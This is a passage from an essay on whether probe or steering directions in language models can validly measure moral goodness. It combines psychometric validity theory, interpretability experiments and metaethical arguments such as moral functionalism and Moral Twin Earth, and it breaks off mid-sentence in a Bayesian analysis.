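The gavagai scores also had statistically significant correlations with the original intelligence questionnaire (0.41), agreeableness (0.09) and openness (0.09). By the usual standards, Maul had a reliable scale with a clear structure and links to other traits. Maul concluded that researchers should treat such results "more as a default expectation for survey response data" than as evidence of validity.

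Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, accept much of Maul's advice but doubt that the studies discredit the standard methods. They point out that the gavagai questionnaire may have measured something. If each person silently replaced "gavagai" with some trait, the answers would reflect how changeable that person thinks the trait is. The items were also nearly interchangeable, and any set of interchangeable items will look reliable. They think it would be much more damaging if items picked at random from different questionnaires did equally well. They add that the standard methods assume the test's author chose sensible items and were never designed to check this.

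To test the first suggestion, Arias et al. asked 610 people who had answered the gavagai items whether they had given the word a meaning. About 81% said they had.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | Share of people | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 17.9% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 50.8% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
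| None | 18.7% | 0.55 | 0.21 |

So the good results came mainly from people who had read a meaning into the nonsense. But this can't explain the results for the pseudo-Latin, which offers no clue to a meaning. In their other study, 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a model with a single underlying trait fitted these answers better than it fitted answers about real adjectives for extraversion.

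Arias et al. then compared the one-trait model with one in which people fall into separate groups. For the invented adjectives, a model with three groups fitted better. About half of the people gave scattered answers, 41% mostly chose "very inaccurate" and 8% mostly chose the midpoint. For the real adjectives, the one-trait model fitted better. The nonsense scale therefore failed this comparison, although it had passed the earlier check of whether a trait could explain the answers.

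They also included seven meaningful items on unrelated subjects, which showed no common structure. The items came from a scale whose author had selected them for being uncorrelated, so this only resembles the test that Rhemtulla and colleagues asked for. The result shows that the analysis can fail to find a common structure, but it is little evidence of what the analysis would find in items picked at random.

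The sentences used to build a goodness direction can be as interchangeable as the gavagai items. If a researcher writes 100 sentences on one template, directions built from each half of the set will agree closely, whether or not the feature the sentences share is goodness.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In interpretability, the counterpart to the nonsense questionnaire is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on the activations of a BERT model with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper takes its name from a study with a similar result, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they had tested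 many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

A probe can succeed even on a random network, because the network still gives different words different activations and the probe can learn which words go with which label. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on a randomized copy of the network and reporting how much better the trained network does. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many others look smaller.

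Moral probes show the same effect. Reblitz-Richardson tested probes for the six moral foundations on OLMo-2 1B before any training. At their best layers, the probes already classified 63% to 75% of the test sentences correctly. Part of this is noise, because each test had only 16 sentences and picking the best of 16 layers inflates the scores. After 3,000 training steps, all six probes had reached 100% at some layer. Training clearly improved accuracy, but 70% on a test like this would be very weak evidence that a probe is a valid measure.

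### Two scores with the same accuracy

A probe can also be perfectly accurate and still measure the wrong mixture of properties. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let *T* be the target, such as whether an act is good, and *N* a nuisance attribute, such as whether the act is pleasant, each either 0 or 1. Let *a* be a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.6, and compare the score *T* with the score *T* + *aN*.

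| Act | *T* | *T* + 0.6*N* |
|---|---|---|
| Good and pleasant | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good and unpleasant | 1 | 1 |
| Bad and pleasant | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad and unpleasant | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are at least 1 for every good act and at most 0.6 for every bad act. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore classifies all four kinds of act correctly with either score, even though pleasantness raises the second score by 0.6. The two scores will be equally accurate in any such test, however many acts it includes.

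Klein measured how often this happens, using four pairs of targets and nuisances and two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each pair, Klein built 70 ordinary probes by varying the layer, the method and its settings. People or language models then edited the test texts to change only the nuisance, for instance by rewriting a restaurant review's comments on the food but not those on the service. Sensitivity is the average change in the score after such an edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A sensitivity of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

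The table shows the range of sensitivity among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe. The nuisance matched the target in 90% of training examples, a correlation of 0.8.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, in a biography | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
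| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In the restaurant reviews, changing only the food moved the outputs of some of the best "service" probes for Qwen most of the way from one class to the other. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to such changes. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

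The correlation in the training data caused most of the problem. In ordinary product reviews, the first person is about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made both features match the target in 90% of training examples, the probes depended on the first person at least as much as on negation. Without this correlation in the training data, the average shift nearly disappeared in three of the four settings. It shrank but still reached 0.28 for some restaurant probes in Qwen, where the directions for service and food overlap.

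Klein tried two remedies for cases where the training data can't be balanced. One is to choose among probes by their accuracy on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticize the food. The other is to estimate the nuisance's direction within each target class and remove it before training the probe. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, choosing by overall accuracy gave a sensitivity of 0.69. Choosing by accuracy on the conflicting texts lowered it to 0.54, and adding probes trained with the nuisance removed lowered it to 0.34. For biographies, the same steps lowered sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and then to 0.03. The remedies reduced average accuracy by at most 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

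Both remedies are easy improvements, but they need labels for the nuisance, so they only work for nuisances that someone has thought of. Accuracy on conflicting texts can't be the only test, because a score that only reversed the nuisance would get all of those texts right.

### Nuisances for a goodness direction

Correlations with other properties are probably stronger for a goodness direction than they were for Klein's probes. In Cho and colleagues' 17 acts, for example, morality and valence coincided almost perfectly, so a direction built from similar acts could depend heavily on valence without losing any accuracy.

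Anyone who proposes a goodness direction should therefore name the likely nuisances and edit a sentence to change each one separately. The edits below all start from "A nurse stayed after her shift to sit with a dying patient."

| Nuisance | Edited sentence |
|---|---|
| First person | I stayed after my shift to sit with a dying patient. |
| Negation | A nurse did not leave after her shift, but sat with a dying patient. |
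| Gender | A nurse stayed after his shift to sit with a dying patient. |
| Pleasant surroundings | On a lovely spring evening, a nurse stayed after her shift to sit with a dying patient. |
| Emotional intensity | A nurse stayed after her shift to sit with a terrified, sobbing patient who was dying. |
| Approval | A nurse stayed after her shift to sit with a dying patient, and her colleagues praised her for it. |

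None of the first four edits should change the score much. The last two are less clear, because staying with a terrified patient may do more good, and praise from colleagues is some evidence about the act. Edits that look harmless can also be faulty. Klein used two language models to screen every edited text, and only 41% of the human-written edits to restaurant reviews passed both. Two other models then checked a sample of the accepted negation edits. One classified 12% as faulty and the other 22%, mostly because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength.

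Klein's second remedy can remove part of what a goodness score should measure, because it treats any effect of the nuisance within a class as an error. That is reasonable when the classes are surgeons and nurses, but bad acts differ in how bad they are. Torture scores below shoplifting on any sensible goodness direction, partly because it causes more pain, and removing the direction for pain within the class of bad acts would remove some of that difference. To avoid this, a researcher could estimate the nuisance direction from acts that people rate as equally bad, or restrict the remedy to nuisances such as gender and first person, which no plausible moral theory treats as relevant in these sentences.

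### Changing the words and keeping the act

Vocabulary is the most obvious confound for a moral probe. Reblitz-Richardson found that a classifier that only counted words was right 86% of the time on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A probe on the model's activations averaged about 95%, so word counts alone could account for most of its accuracy.

The pairs that keep the verb and change the context are harder. They come in four kinds, which differ in the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no distinguishing words with the others. Averaged over the four choices of test kind, the probe was right 85% of the time and word counting 60%. With random weights, the probe got about 55%. This is one of the few tests of a moral probe where researchers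 have shown that a worthless measure fails.

Word counting may be too weak a baseline, though. It treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, while a language model gives similar activations to words with similar meanings. A probe that had learned only that "protect" is a nicer word than "humiliate" could apply this to "safe" and "hurt". A fairer baseline would represent each word's meaning as a vector but ignore context. Some of the pairs are evidence against this explanation. Giving a loaf to a "hungry" stranger is better than giving it to a "wealthy" one, although "wealthy" is the more pleasant word, and accuracy was at least 80% for all four kinds of pair. A probe might also respond to oddness, since some of the immoral versions are odd, such as keeping a surprise secret to keep one's sister "hurt".

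Reblitz-Richardson describes three standard controls for vocabulary but did not run them:

- Leave out every training pair that contains a certain word, such as "betray", and test on those pairs.
- Paraphrase the test sentences without changing their moral content.
- Write pairs in which a surface cue, such as sentence length, no longer goes with the moral label.

The test across kinds of pair doesn't separate the moral label from cues such as oddness, so Reblitz-Richardson seems to overstate its coverage in arguing that it already covers everything except paraphrase.

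To run a paraphrase check, a researcher could describe each of 50 acts in five ways, then compare the variance in scores between acts with the variance between descriptions of the same act. If these variances are 4 and 1, about 80% of the variance in a single score comes from the act and 20% from the wording. This tests reliability more than validity, since a direction that measures valence would also pass.

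*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes a stricter version. It defines a "vocabulary trap" as a case where incidental wording changes a model's verdict, or its reasons, although the morally relevant content is the same. To establish one, researchers would need independent judges to confirm that the paraphrases are morally equivalent, a predetermined rule for coding the verdicts, and an intervention showing that particular internal features mediate the effect. The paper presents the trap as a hypothesis and doesn't claim to have found one.

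An effect can also be much smaller on new sentences. Liga and colleagues removed sparse autoencoder features that seemed specific to moral judgments. When they selected the features on half of their sentence pairs and tested on the other half, removing them had about half the effect it had when they used the same pairs for both. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, removing the features reduced the difference between better and worse acts by 5% to 10% for four of ten feature sets and had no specifically moral effect for the other six. The researchers leave open whether the remaining effect reflects more than the valence of moral words.

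### Reversal under negation

Adding "not" to a sentence can change its meaning while keeping nearly all its words, so negation is a good way to catch a score that depends on vocabulary. However, negating a description of an act doesn't simply reverse its moral value.

| Sentence | Goodness score | Score that follows the other words |
|---|---|---|
| She pulled the drowning child out of the river. | High | High |
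| She did not pull the drowning child out of the river, though she easily could have. | Low | High |
| He poisoned the well. | Low | Low |
| He did not poison the well. | About neutral | Low |

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) reports a related test on 16 models. It used pairs of harmful and safe statements, mostly about social groups. Some pairs differed only by an added "not", while others differed more in wording, as in "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

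Their probe uses a method called contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. The researcher adds "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, and the probe assigns them probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is meant to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for both.

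Sadiekh and colleagues then calculated a contradiction index for each pair, where *s* is the safe statement and *h* the harmful one:

*p*(*s*, Yes) × *p*(*h*, Yes) + *p*(*s*, No) × *p*(*h*, No)

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and gives "No" the remainder, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. If it instead gives "Yes" a high probability for both statements, 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to 0.77.

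A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the average index by 0.32, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probes evidently responded to the meaning of "not", not just to an extra word in that position.

But the probes were often poor. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the larger models' layers and in under 2% of the smaller models' layers. Even in the larger models' layers that reached 75%, the median index was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for a probe that answered 0.5 to everything. The test also can't separate goodness from truth, because the method is designed to find what a model treats as true and the harmful statements were mostly false claims about people. Sentences about acts, like those in the table above, would test a goodness direction better.

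### Calibration on known concepts

All these checks would be more convincing if researchers knew how often bad directions fail them. Researchers can measure this by running the whole procedure on concepts that do have a criterion, such as the price of objects. They could build price directions using the same number of sentences, the same way of choosing a layer and the same tests that they plan to use for goodness. They should make some of these directions bad on purpose, for instance by always placing the expensive objects in pleasant scenes. Since the real prices are known, they can measure what fraction of the good directions and of the bad ones pass, and use these two rates to calculate how much a pass should raise their confidence that a direction is valid.

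Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) carried out part of such a program in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used grammar rules to generate over 380,000 sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them control how correlated two concepts were in the training data and test how well different methods recovered each one in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

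Probes recovered the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and their performance stayed steady until the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5. Klein's results are less reassuring. When the nuisance matched the target in 70% of training examples, a correlation of 0.4, the most accurate restaurant probes for Qwen still had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54. The two findings are compatible, because Mueller and colleagues judged a probe by how strongly its score correlated with its own concept. If *T* and *N* are independent and vary equally, the correlation of *T* + 0.3*N* with *T* is

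1 / √(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96

so a considerable leak hardly lowers it. Mueller and colleagues also checked that each probe was no better than chance at classifying the other concepts, but *T* + 0.3*N* would pass that check too, since with a suitable cut-off it classifies exactly as *T* does.

They found a larger problem when they steered. Although most sparse autoencoder features responded to a single concept, steering along one often changed several. They divided each feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the others, and the average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. The side effects together were therefore usually larger than the intended effect, although they were spread over several concepts. A researcher with labels only for goodness would have missed these side effects.

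Failure on known concepts counts against a procedure for measuring goodness more than success counts in its favor. If a procedure can't separate tense from sentiment in simple sentences, nobody should trust it to separate goodness from approval. Success is weaker evidence because tense falls into clear categories and usually shows in the verb's form, while goodness comes in degrees and depends on the situation. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences cover a much narrower range than ordinary text and that they studied only four concepts, all categorical.

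Calibration also assumes that the labels are right, as they are for tense. A better stand-in for goodness would be a property that people often misjudge but that has a criterion, such as how many people die from each cause per year. People tend to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimate deaths from common diseases. A researcher could build a direction from people's estimates and see whether its scores follow the estimates or the mortality statistics. If they followed the statistics, the direction would be more accurate than the labels it was built from. Even then, the result might not carry over to goodness, because the model was probably trained on the mortality statistics and no such statistics exist for goodness.

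## Whether a network of relations fixes what is measured

Even if a direction passed all these checks, showed every predicted relation and influenced the model's choices, someone could still ask whether it measures goodness or only something that behaves the same way. The answer depends on what determines which property a score measures. Psychologists disagree about this, and philosophers have had a very similar dispute about what determines which property a moral word refers to.

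### Networks, causes and uses

For Cronbach and Meehl, the laws about anxiety give the word "anxiety" its meaning, so a score that has anxiety's place in those laws measures anxiety. The meaning can change as the network of laws grows. In one of their examples, a psychologist tries seven intelligence tests, finds that the four on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate, and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then scores on a block puzzle, with instructions given in mime, turn out to depend strongly on the factor those four tests share, and the psychologist has to reconsider.

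In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject the view that a network of relations fixes what a test measures. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is therefore valid whatever laws people accept about temperature. They want researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

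A goodness direction may not meet either condition. If nothing is really good or bad, as some philosophers believe, no direction measures goodness, however well its scores correlate with other things. Many of the acts that researchers describe also never happened. For example, the nurse who stayed with a dying patient is invented, so the goodness of her act can't have caused the score. At most, the goodness of real acts like hers affected what people wrote about them, and a model learned from that writing.

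Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, points out that the causal account doesn't specify how much of the variation in scores must come from the attribute. If some is enough, which is probably what Borsboom and colleagues meant, then a valid measure of any effect of an attribute is also a valid measure of the attribute. People presumably approve of some acts because they are good, so a direction for popular approval would count as a valid measure of goodness. A stricter version would require that every difference in the attribute affects the scores and that nothing else does. Even the best intelligence test fails this requirement, because it has too few questions to register every difference in intelligence, and mood and motivation also affect the results.

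Larroulet Philippi concludes that the validity of a measure depends on its purpose. A direction that partly tracks approval may be good enough to tell rescues from massacres, but it would be a poor way to find out where prevailing opinion is wrong.

Messick and Michael Kane treat validity as a property of the inferences and decisions people base on scores. On this view, the evidence might support using a goodness direction to flag cruel text but not to rank charities. This approach avoids the question of whether goodness exists. In *Measuring the non-existent*, Zhao quotes Kane's protest that in many testing situations "talk of Truth seems hollow". Larroulet Philippi objects that Messick's definition describes validation instead of validity, and that the two differ roughly as justified belief differs from true belief. A direction could measure goodness without anyone having good reason to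 think so, and a direction with excellent evidence behind it could measure approval instead. The objection seems right, because knowing which uses of a score are justified doesn't establish what the score measures.

### Networks as a middle course for language models

Freiesleben argues that networks of relations are the best available framework for studying the capabilities of language models. The causal account would require a model to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, which is hard to establish. Interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. The view that validity belongs to inferences does little to help researchers work out what reasoning is, and Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network.

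Borsboom objects that few if any psychological terms can be identified unambiguously by their place in a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may be too simple because testing the same people on many constructs is hard, whereas running more tests on the same models is easy. Freiesleben also thinks that agreement with a network matters whether or not the construct exists. If a real causal structure produces the scores, it should also produce systematic correlations, so a good measure has to show them. If there is no such structure, the correlations still partly justify describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

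This is a reasonable defense of calling a model a good reasoner, since people mostly use that description to predict what the model will do. It works less well for a goodness direction, because someone who uses the direction to choose between two acts wants to know which act is better, not whether "good" is a convenient name for a pattern in the scores. Testing more relations helps only if some of them distinguish goodness from the other properties the direction might measure.

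In *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, the psychologist Brian Haig calls the idea that theories are nomological networks outmoded and proposes treating them as networks of explanations that support one another. He would also separate evaluating theories from validating tests. For a goodness direction, the explanatory view would mean asking why its scores correlate with harm as well as whether they do. The model might take harm into account when it evaluates an act, or it might only have learned that writers tend to use "cruel" and "hurt" together.

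The second explanation is a serious possibility for any model trained on text. *Measuring the menu, not the food* argues that some of the relations psychologists find probably hold only because the words are related in meaning. For example, people who describe themselves as anxious will also say that they worry, but this correlation may reflect the meanings of the words more than the nature of anxiety. Language models learn such relations between words extremely well, so a set of moral directions might fit the predicted network for the same reason. A psychologist would regard this as a flaw, but some philosophers think that moral words get their meaning from their relations to other words.

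### Moral functionalism and the Ramsey sentence

Frank Jackson developed this view under the name of moral functionalism. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, hold that moral terms get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the body of ordinary beliefs about right and wrong. Folk morality contains three kinds of clause, and each has a rough counterpart in tests of moral directions.

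| Kind of clause | Example | Counterpart for directions |
|---|---|---|
| Input: from nonmoral descriptions to moral terms | Killing is typically wrong. | Scores for described acts |
| Internal role: between moral terms | The best option is always permissible. | Correlations between moral directions |
| Output: from moral beliefs to behavior | People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. | Effects of steering on choices |

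Jackson and Pettit's simplest argument for the view is that it explains how people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it sometimes permits punishing the innocent (which concerns an input clause), that it always requires people to do what is best (an internal role clause), and that nobody could live up to it (an output clause). Jackson and Pettit think the debate would be over if utilitarians could show that all the implications are acceptable on reflection, because the meaning of the moral terms would impose no further requirement.

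Defining moral terms by their roles looks circular, since the clauses about each term mention the others. A technique named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey removes the circle. Here is a tiny folk morality with three moral terms, "good", "wrong" and "blameworthy":

- Relieving pain is usually good, and torturing people for fun is wrong.
- No act is both good and wrong, and wrong acts done on purpose are blameworthy.
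- People who believe that an act is good tend to do it.

To get the *Ramsey sentence*, replace each moral term with a variable and assert that something fits:

There are properties *x*, *y* and *z* such that relieving pain usually has *x*, torturing people for fun has *y*, no act has both *x* and *y*, acts that have *y* and are done on purpose also have *z*, and people tend to do acts they believe have *x*.

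If *T*(*x*, *y*, *z*) stands for everything after "such that" and ∃ means "there is", the sentence is ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* *T*(*x*, *y*, *z*). An act *a* is then good if and only if

∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (*a* has *x* and *T*(*x*, *y*, *z*))

This definition of "good" contains no moral words. "Wrong" and "blameworthy" get matching definitions, with "*a* has *y*" and "*a* has *z*".

The method works as intended only if exactly one set of properties fits. Robinson says in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* that moral terms refer to the members of the unique set that satisfies the theory, or comes near enough, if there is one. If no set fits, nothing is good. If two sets fit, an act could have the property that one set assigns to "good" and the property that the other assigns to "wrong", and the definitions would make it both good and wrong.

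Many people first object that the meaning of "wrong" stays the same while people argue about which acts are wrong. Borsboom and colleagues might similarly object that anxiety stays the same while psychologists revise their laws about it. Jackson and Pettit ask in reply what else could fix the meaning. They argue that the intention to use the word as others do isn't enough, because people don't always do what they intend. They also see no reason to believe in special moral properties that only moral words can pick out.

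Since people's present moral beliefs are partly inconsistent, Jackson defines moral terms by their role in *mature folk morality*, which is what folk morality would become after debate and critical reflection. Nobody can consult mature folk morality yet, and researchers predict a goodness direction's relations from present moral ideas, so a direction could have all the predicted relations and still not fit mature folk morality.

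Robinson suggests that debate could end in a "bogus" consensus. Moral functionalists would then need an account of good moral reasoning to tell real maturity from the bogus kind, and would have to show that ordinary people are already committed to that account. Jackson and Pettit hope for convergence but concede that there may be several mature moralities whose terms differ slightly in meaning.

### The permutation problem

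In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith described one way such definitions can fail. If the clauses about two terms are symmetrical, swapping the terms leaves the theory unchanged, so the Ramsey sentence doesn't distinguish them. Colors are the standard example. Orange is more like red than yellow is, and more like yellow than red is. Swapping "red" and "yellow" gives the same two statements in the opposite order.

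Moral directions can have the same problem. A researcher might predict these correlations:

| | Good | Approved | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.6 | | |
| Polite | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

The researcher then finds three directions, *A*, *B* and *C*. *B* correlates at 0.6 with both *A* and *C*, and *A* and *C* correlate at 0.4 with each other. *B* has to be approval, but *A* could be goodness and *C* politeness, or the other way round.

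The correlations also don't determine which end of each direction is the good one. Multiplying all the scores by −1 leaves every correlation the same, so the end taken to be good could be the bad end in every direction. This is why Freire and colleagues needed labels to orient their component.

A moral functionalist can reply that the input clauses break the symmetry. In the tiny theory, torturing people for fun has *y* and relieving pain usually has *x*, so *x* and *y* can't trade places. Smith worried that many truisms about morality explain one moral term by another, which may leave too few connections to anything nonmoral. Researchers testing directions don't face that shortage, because they can write as many cases as they like. For example, eating noisily at a formal dinner is rude but hardly wicked, and swindling someone politely is wicked. A few such cases would show which direction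 is politeness and which end is which.

Steering is a less reliable way to settle this. The output clause suggests that the goodness direction is the one that makes the model more willing to do an act, but the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found does that too. A model with an evil persona might also become less willing to do an act as its goodness score rises, so a researcher who relied on choices alone could mistake bad for good.

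### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticized Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. If a theory claims only that there is some relation with a certain structure, it is true of any collection with enough members, because any way of arranging the members counts as a relation. For example, the claim that some relation ranks six acts from lowest to highest amounts to the claim that there are six acts, because any six acts can be listed in some order.

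Ramsey sentences are nearly as easy to satisfy if any arbitrary list of acts counts as a property. Moral functionalism is partly protected from this problem because its clauses use words such as "pain" and "killing" in their ordinary senses, and so describe more than structure. Jackson and Pettit also argue that moral terms are useful because they pick out properties that people can reason about and tend to promote. That would rule out an arbitrary list of acts, which nobody reasons about or is moved by.

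For directions, the objection becomes a point about algebra. Take 300 acts with activations *h*₁ to *h*₃₀₀ in OLMo-2 1B, and write down any 300 scores, *s*₁ to *s*₃₀₀. A direction with those scores has to satisfy

*v* · *h*₁ = *s*₁, *v* · *h*₂ = *s*₂, …, *v* · *h*₃₀₀ = *s*₃₀₀

These are 300 equations with 2,048 unknowns, one for each number in an activation. They have a solution for any choice of scores, provided that no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Scaling *v* to length one multiplies all the scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect the correlations. A researcher could therefore take almost any model, including one with random weights, and find a direction whose scores on these acts have all the predicted relations. The researcher could also change *v* in 2,048 − 300 = 1,748 independent ways without changing any of the 300 original scores, and these changes can give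 other acts almost any score.

The existence of directions with the right relations is therefore not evidence that any of them measures moral goodness. A direction's having these relations is evidence only if a researcher found the direction in some other way, or on other acts. Testing on new acts helps because a direction fitted to arbitrary scores for 300 acts will usually lose the predicted relations on another 300. Interventions also help, since there is no reason to expect steering along such a direction to affect moral judgments more than steering along a random one. Requiring that the model use the direction is much like requiring that people reason about a property and act on it. Both requirements exclude arbitrary properties, but neither helps a researcher choose between two properties that people or models do use.

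### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons constructed a case of this kind in the early 1990s. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains that they were attacking theories on which a natural fact, such as what causes people to use a moral word, determines which natural property the word refers to. In their case, people's use of "right" on Earth responds to whether an act maximizes happiness, so on such a theory "right" refers to maximizing happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to praise acts and to decide what to do, but their use responds to a different property, such as respecting certain duties.

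An Earthling and a Twin may argue about a promise that someone broke to make others happier. The Earthling calls the act right and the Twin denies it. According to the theory, both are correct because they are talking about different properties. *Moral Kombat* describes the general pattern as one speaker asserting P while the other asserts not-Q. Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly disagree, and that the theory is therefore false.

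They later used the same thought experiment against moral functionalism. If the role of "right" includes its input clauses, the word has different roles on the two planets, and therefore different meanings. If the role includes only the connections to praise and choice, it is the same on both planets, but a different property fills it on each.

Jackson and Pettit accept that some moral disagreements may be merely verbal. They argue that every theory of moral language has to allow for this, because it is an empirical question whether two people mean the same thing by a word. Robinson thinks that people can, in a sense, disagree even when their statements don't contradict each other. In Robinson's example, human life is sacrosanct under one person's concept of what is right, which rules out voluntary euthanasia, while well-being and autonomy take priority under another's. Robinson holds that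 in some such disputes there is no neutral standpoint from which to ask who is correct.

*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) proposes that moral terms refer to *moral kinds*, by analogy with natural kinds such as gold. What belongs to a kind doesn't depend on what people believe about it, so people with very different moral views can still be talking about the same thing.

The problem would arise for directions if researchers trained one model on text from Earth and another on text from Moral Twin Earth, then built a goodness direction in each.

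| Act | Earth model | Twin model |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a child out of a river | High | High |
| Robbing a pensioner | Low | Low |
| Breaking a promise to make others somewhat happier | High | Low |

If acts like the last one are rare in the test set, both directions could show all the predicted relations to harm, virtue, pleasantness and the rest. Adding more such acts would show that the directions differ, but not which one is right, because raters on each planet would agree with their planet's model. Steering wouldn't show which one is right either, since each model could use its direction in the same way.

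A milder version of the two-planet problem could arise between real models trained on text from different cultures. If Jackson and Pettit are right, the two models' directions may measure slightly different properties, both called "good". If moral terms instead refer to moral kinds, at least one direction gives the wrong result for the broken promise. People could be mistaken about which objects were gold because real samples shared a property, which chemists later identified as their atomic number. To show which direction is wrong, a researcher would similarly need to know what good acts have in common, which requires a moral theory.

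## How far passing the tests supports a claim about goodness

Suppose that a direction passes every test. A researcher could draw any of three conclusions from this, each harder to support than the one before:

- The model has a stable evaluative variable. It computes one quantity for the acts it reads about and uses it in the same way whatever the wording, the subject or the role it is playing.
- The variable matches the human concept of goodness. It sorts acts as people do when they use the word "good" competently.
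- The variable tracks what is in fact good, even where people are mistaken.

The claim that a model has a stable variable is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. Yu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers could read moral foundations from activations, especially in the middle layers. They also cite models whose judgments of particular cases didn't fit the principles they endorsed, and models whose moral justifications changed to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. Such models could still have a stable variable if other influences also shape their answers.

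Most of the evidence that the direction matches the human concept of goodness is agreement with human ratings, which can't show whether the direction measures goodness or approval. These are different concepts, because someone who says "Nearly everyone approved of slavery, and it was wrong" isn't contradicting themselves.

Evidence that a direction matches ordinary moral judgment can even count against the claim that it measures what is in fact good. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, imagine a measure built on utilitarian principles. It would rate giving $20,000 to the global poor above spending the money on one's child's college tuition, a ranking that most people would find hard to accept. If utilitarians are right, a direction that scores the donation higher measures goodness better even though it matches ordinary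 judgment less well.

### What a pass does to the probabilities

A test result favors one reading of a direction over another only if the two readings predict different results. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. For each reading, multiply its prior probability by the chance that a direction of that kind would pass, then divide by the total for all the readings:

*P*(reading | pass) = *P*(reading) × *P*(pass | reading) / *P*(pass)

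The table uses invented numbers for three readings. It assumes that exactly one reading is true, although a real direction may blend several properties.

| What the direction tracks | Prior | Chance of a pass | Product | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| What people call good | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Valence only | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
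| Total | 1 | | 0.62 | 1 |

Passing the test modestly raises the probability that the direction tracks goodness, from 0.20 to 0.29, but only because it makes valence a less probable explanation. Popular opinion remains twice as probable as goodness, as it was before the test.

More tests of the same kind don't help much. If each one is independent and has the same pass rates, a second pass raises the probability of goodness to 0.32, and further passes bring it closer to one third without reaching it. By then the valence reading is almost ruled out, and the researcher can be confident that the direction tracks either goodness or what people call good.

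Assuming equal pass rates may also overstate the probability that the direction measures goodness, because a direction that avoids the raters' mistakes scores lower on the tests. If a goodness direction had a 0.8 chance of passing instead of 0.9, popular opinion would be 2.25 times as probable as goodness after a pass, instead of twice as probable.

### Separating goodness from popular opinion

To separate these two readings, a researcher needs cases where most people are wrong, and has to decide which cases those are. Suppose a researcher collects some and counts it as a pass if the direction mostly gives the researcher's verdicts instead of the majority's. If the researcher is right about the cases, a direction that tracks goodness passes with a probability of 0.8. If the researcher is wrong, the majority is right, and the same direction passes only by accident, with a probability of 0.2.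 Directions for popular opinion or valence also have a 0.2 chance of passing by accident. If *q* is the probability that the researcher is right, the chance that a goodness direction passes is

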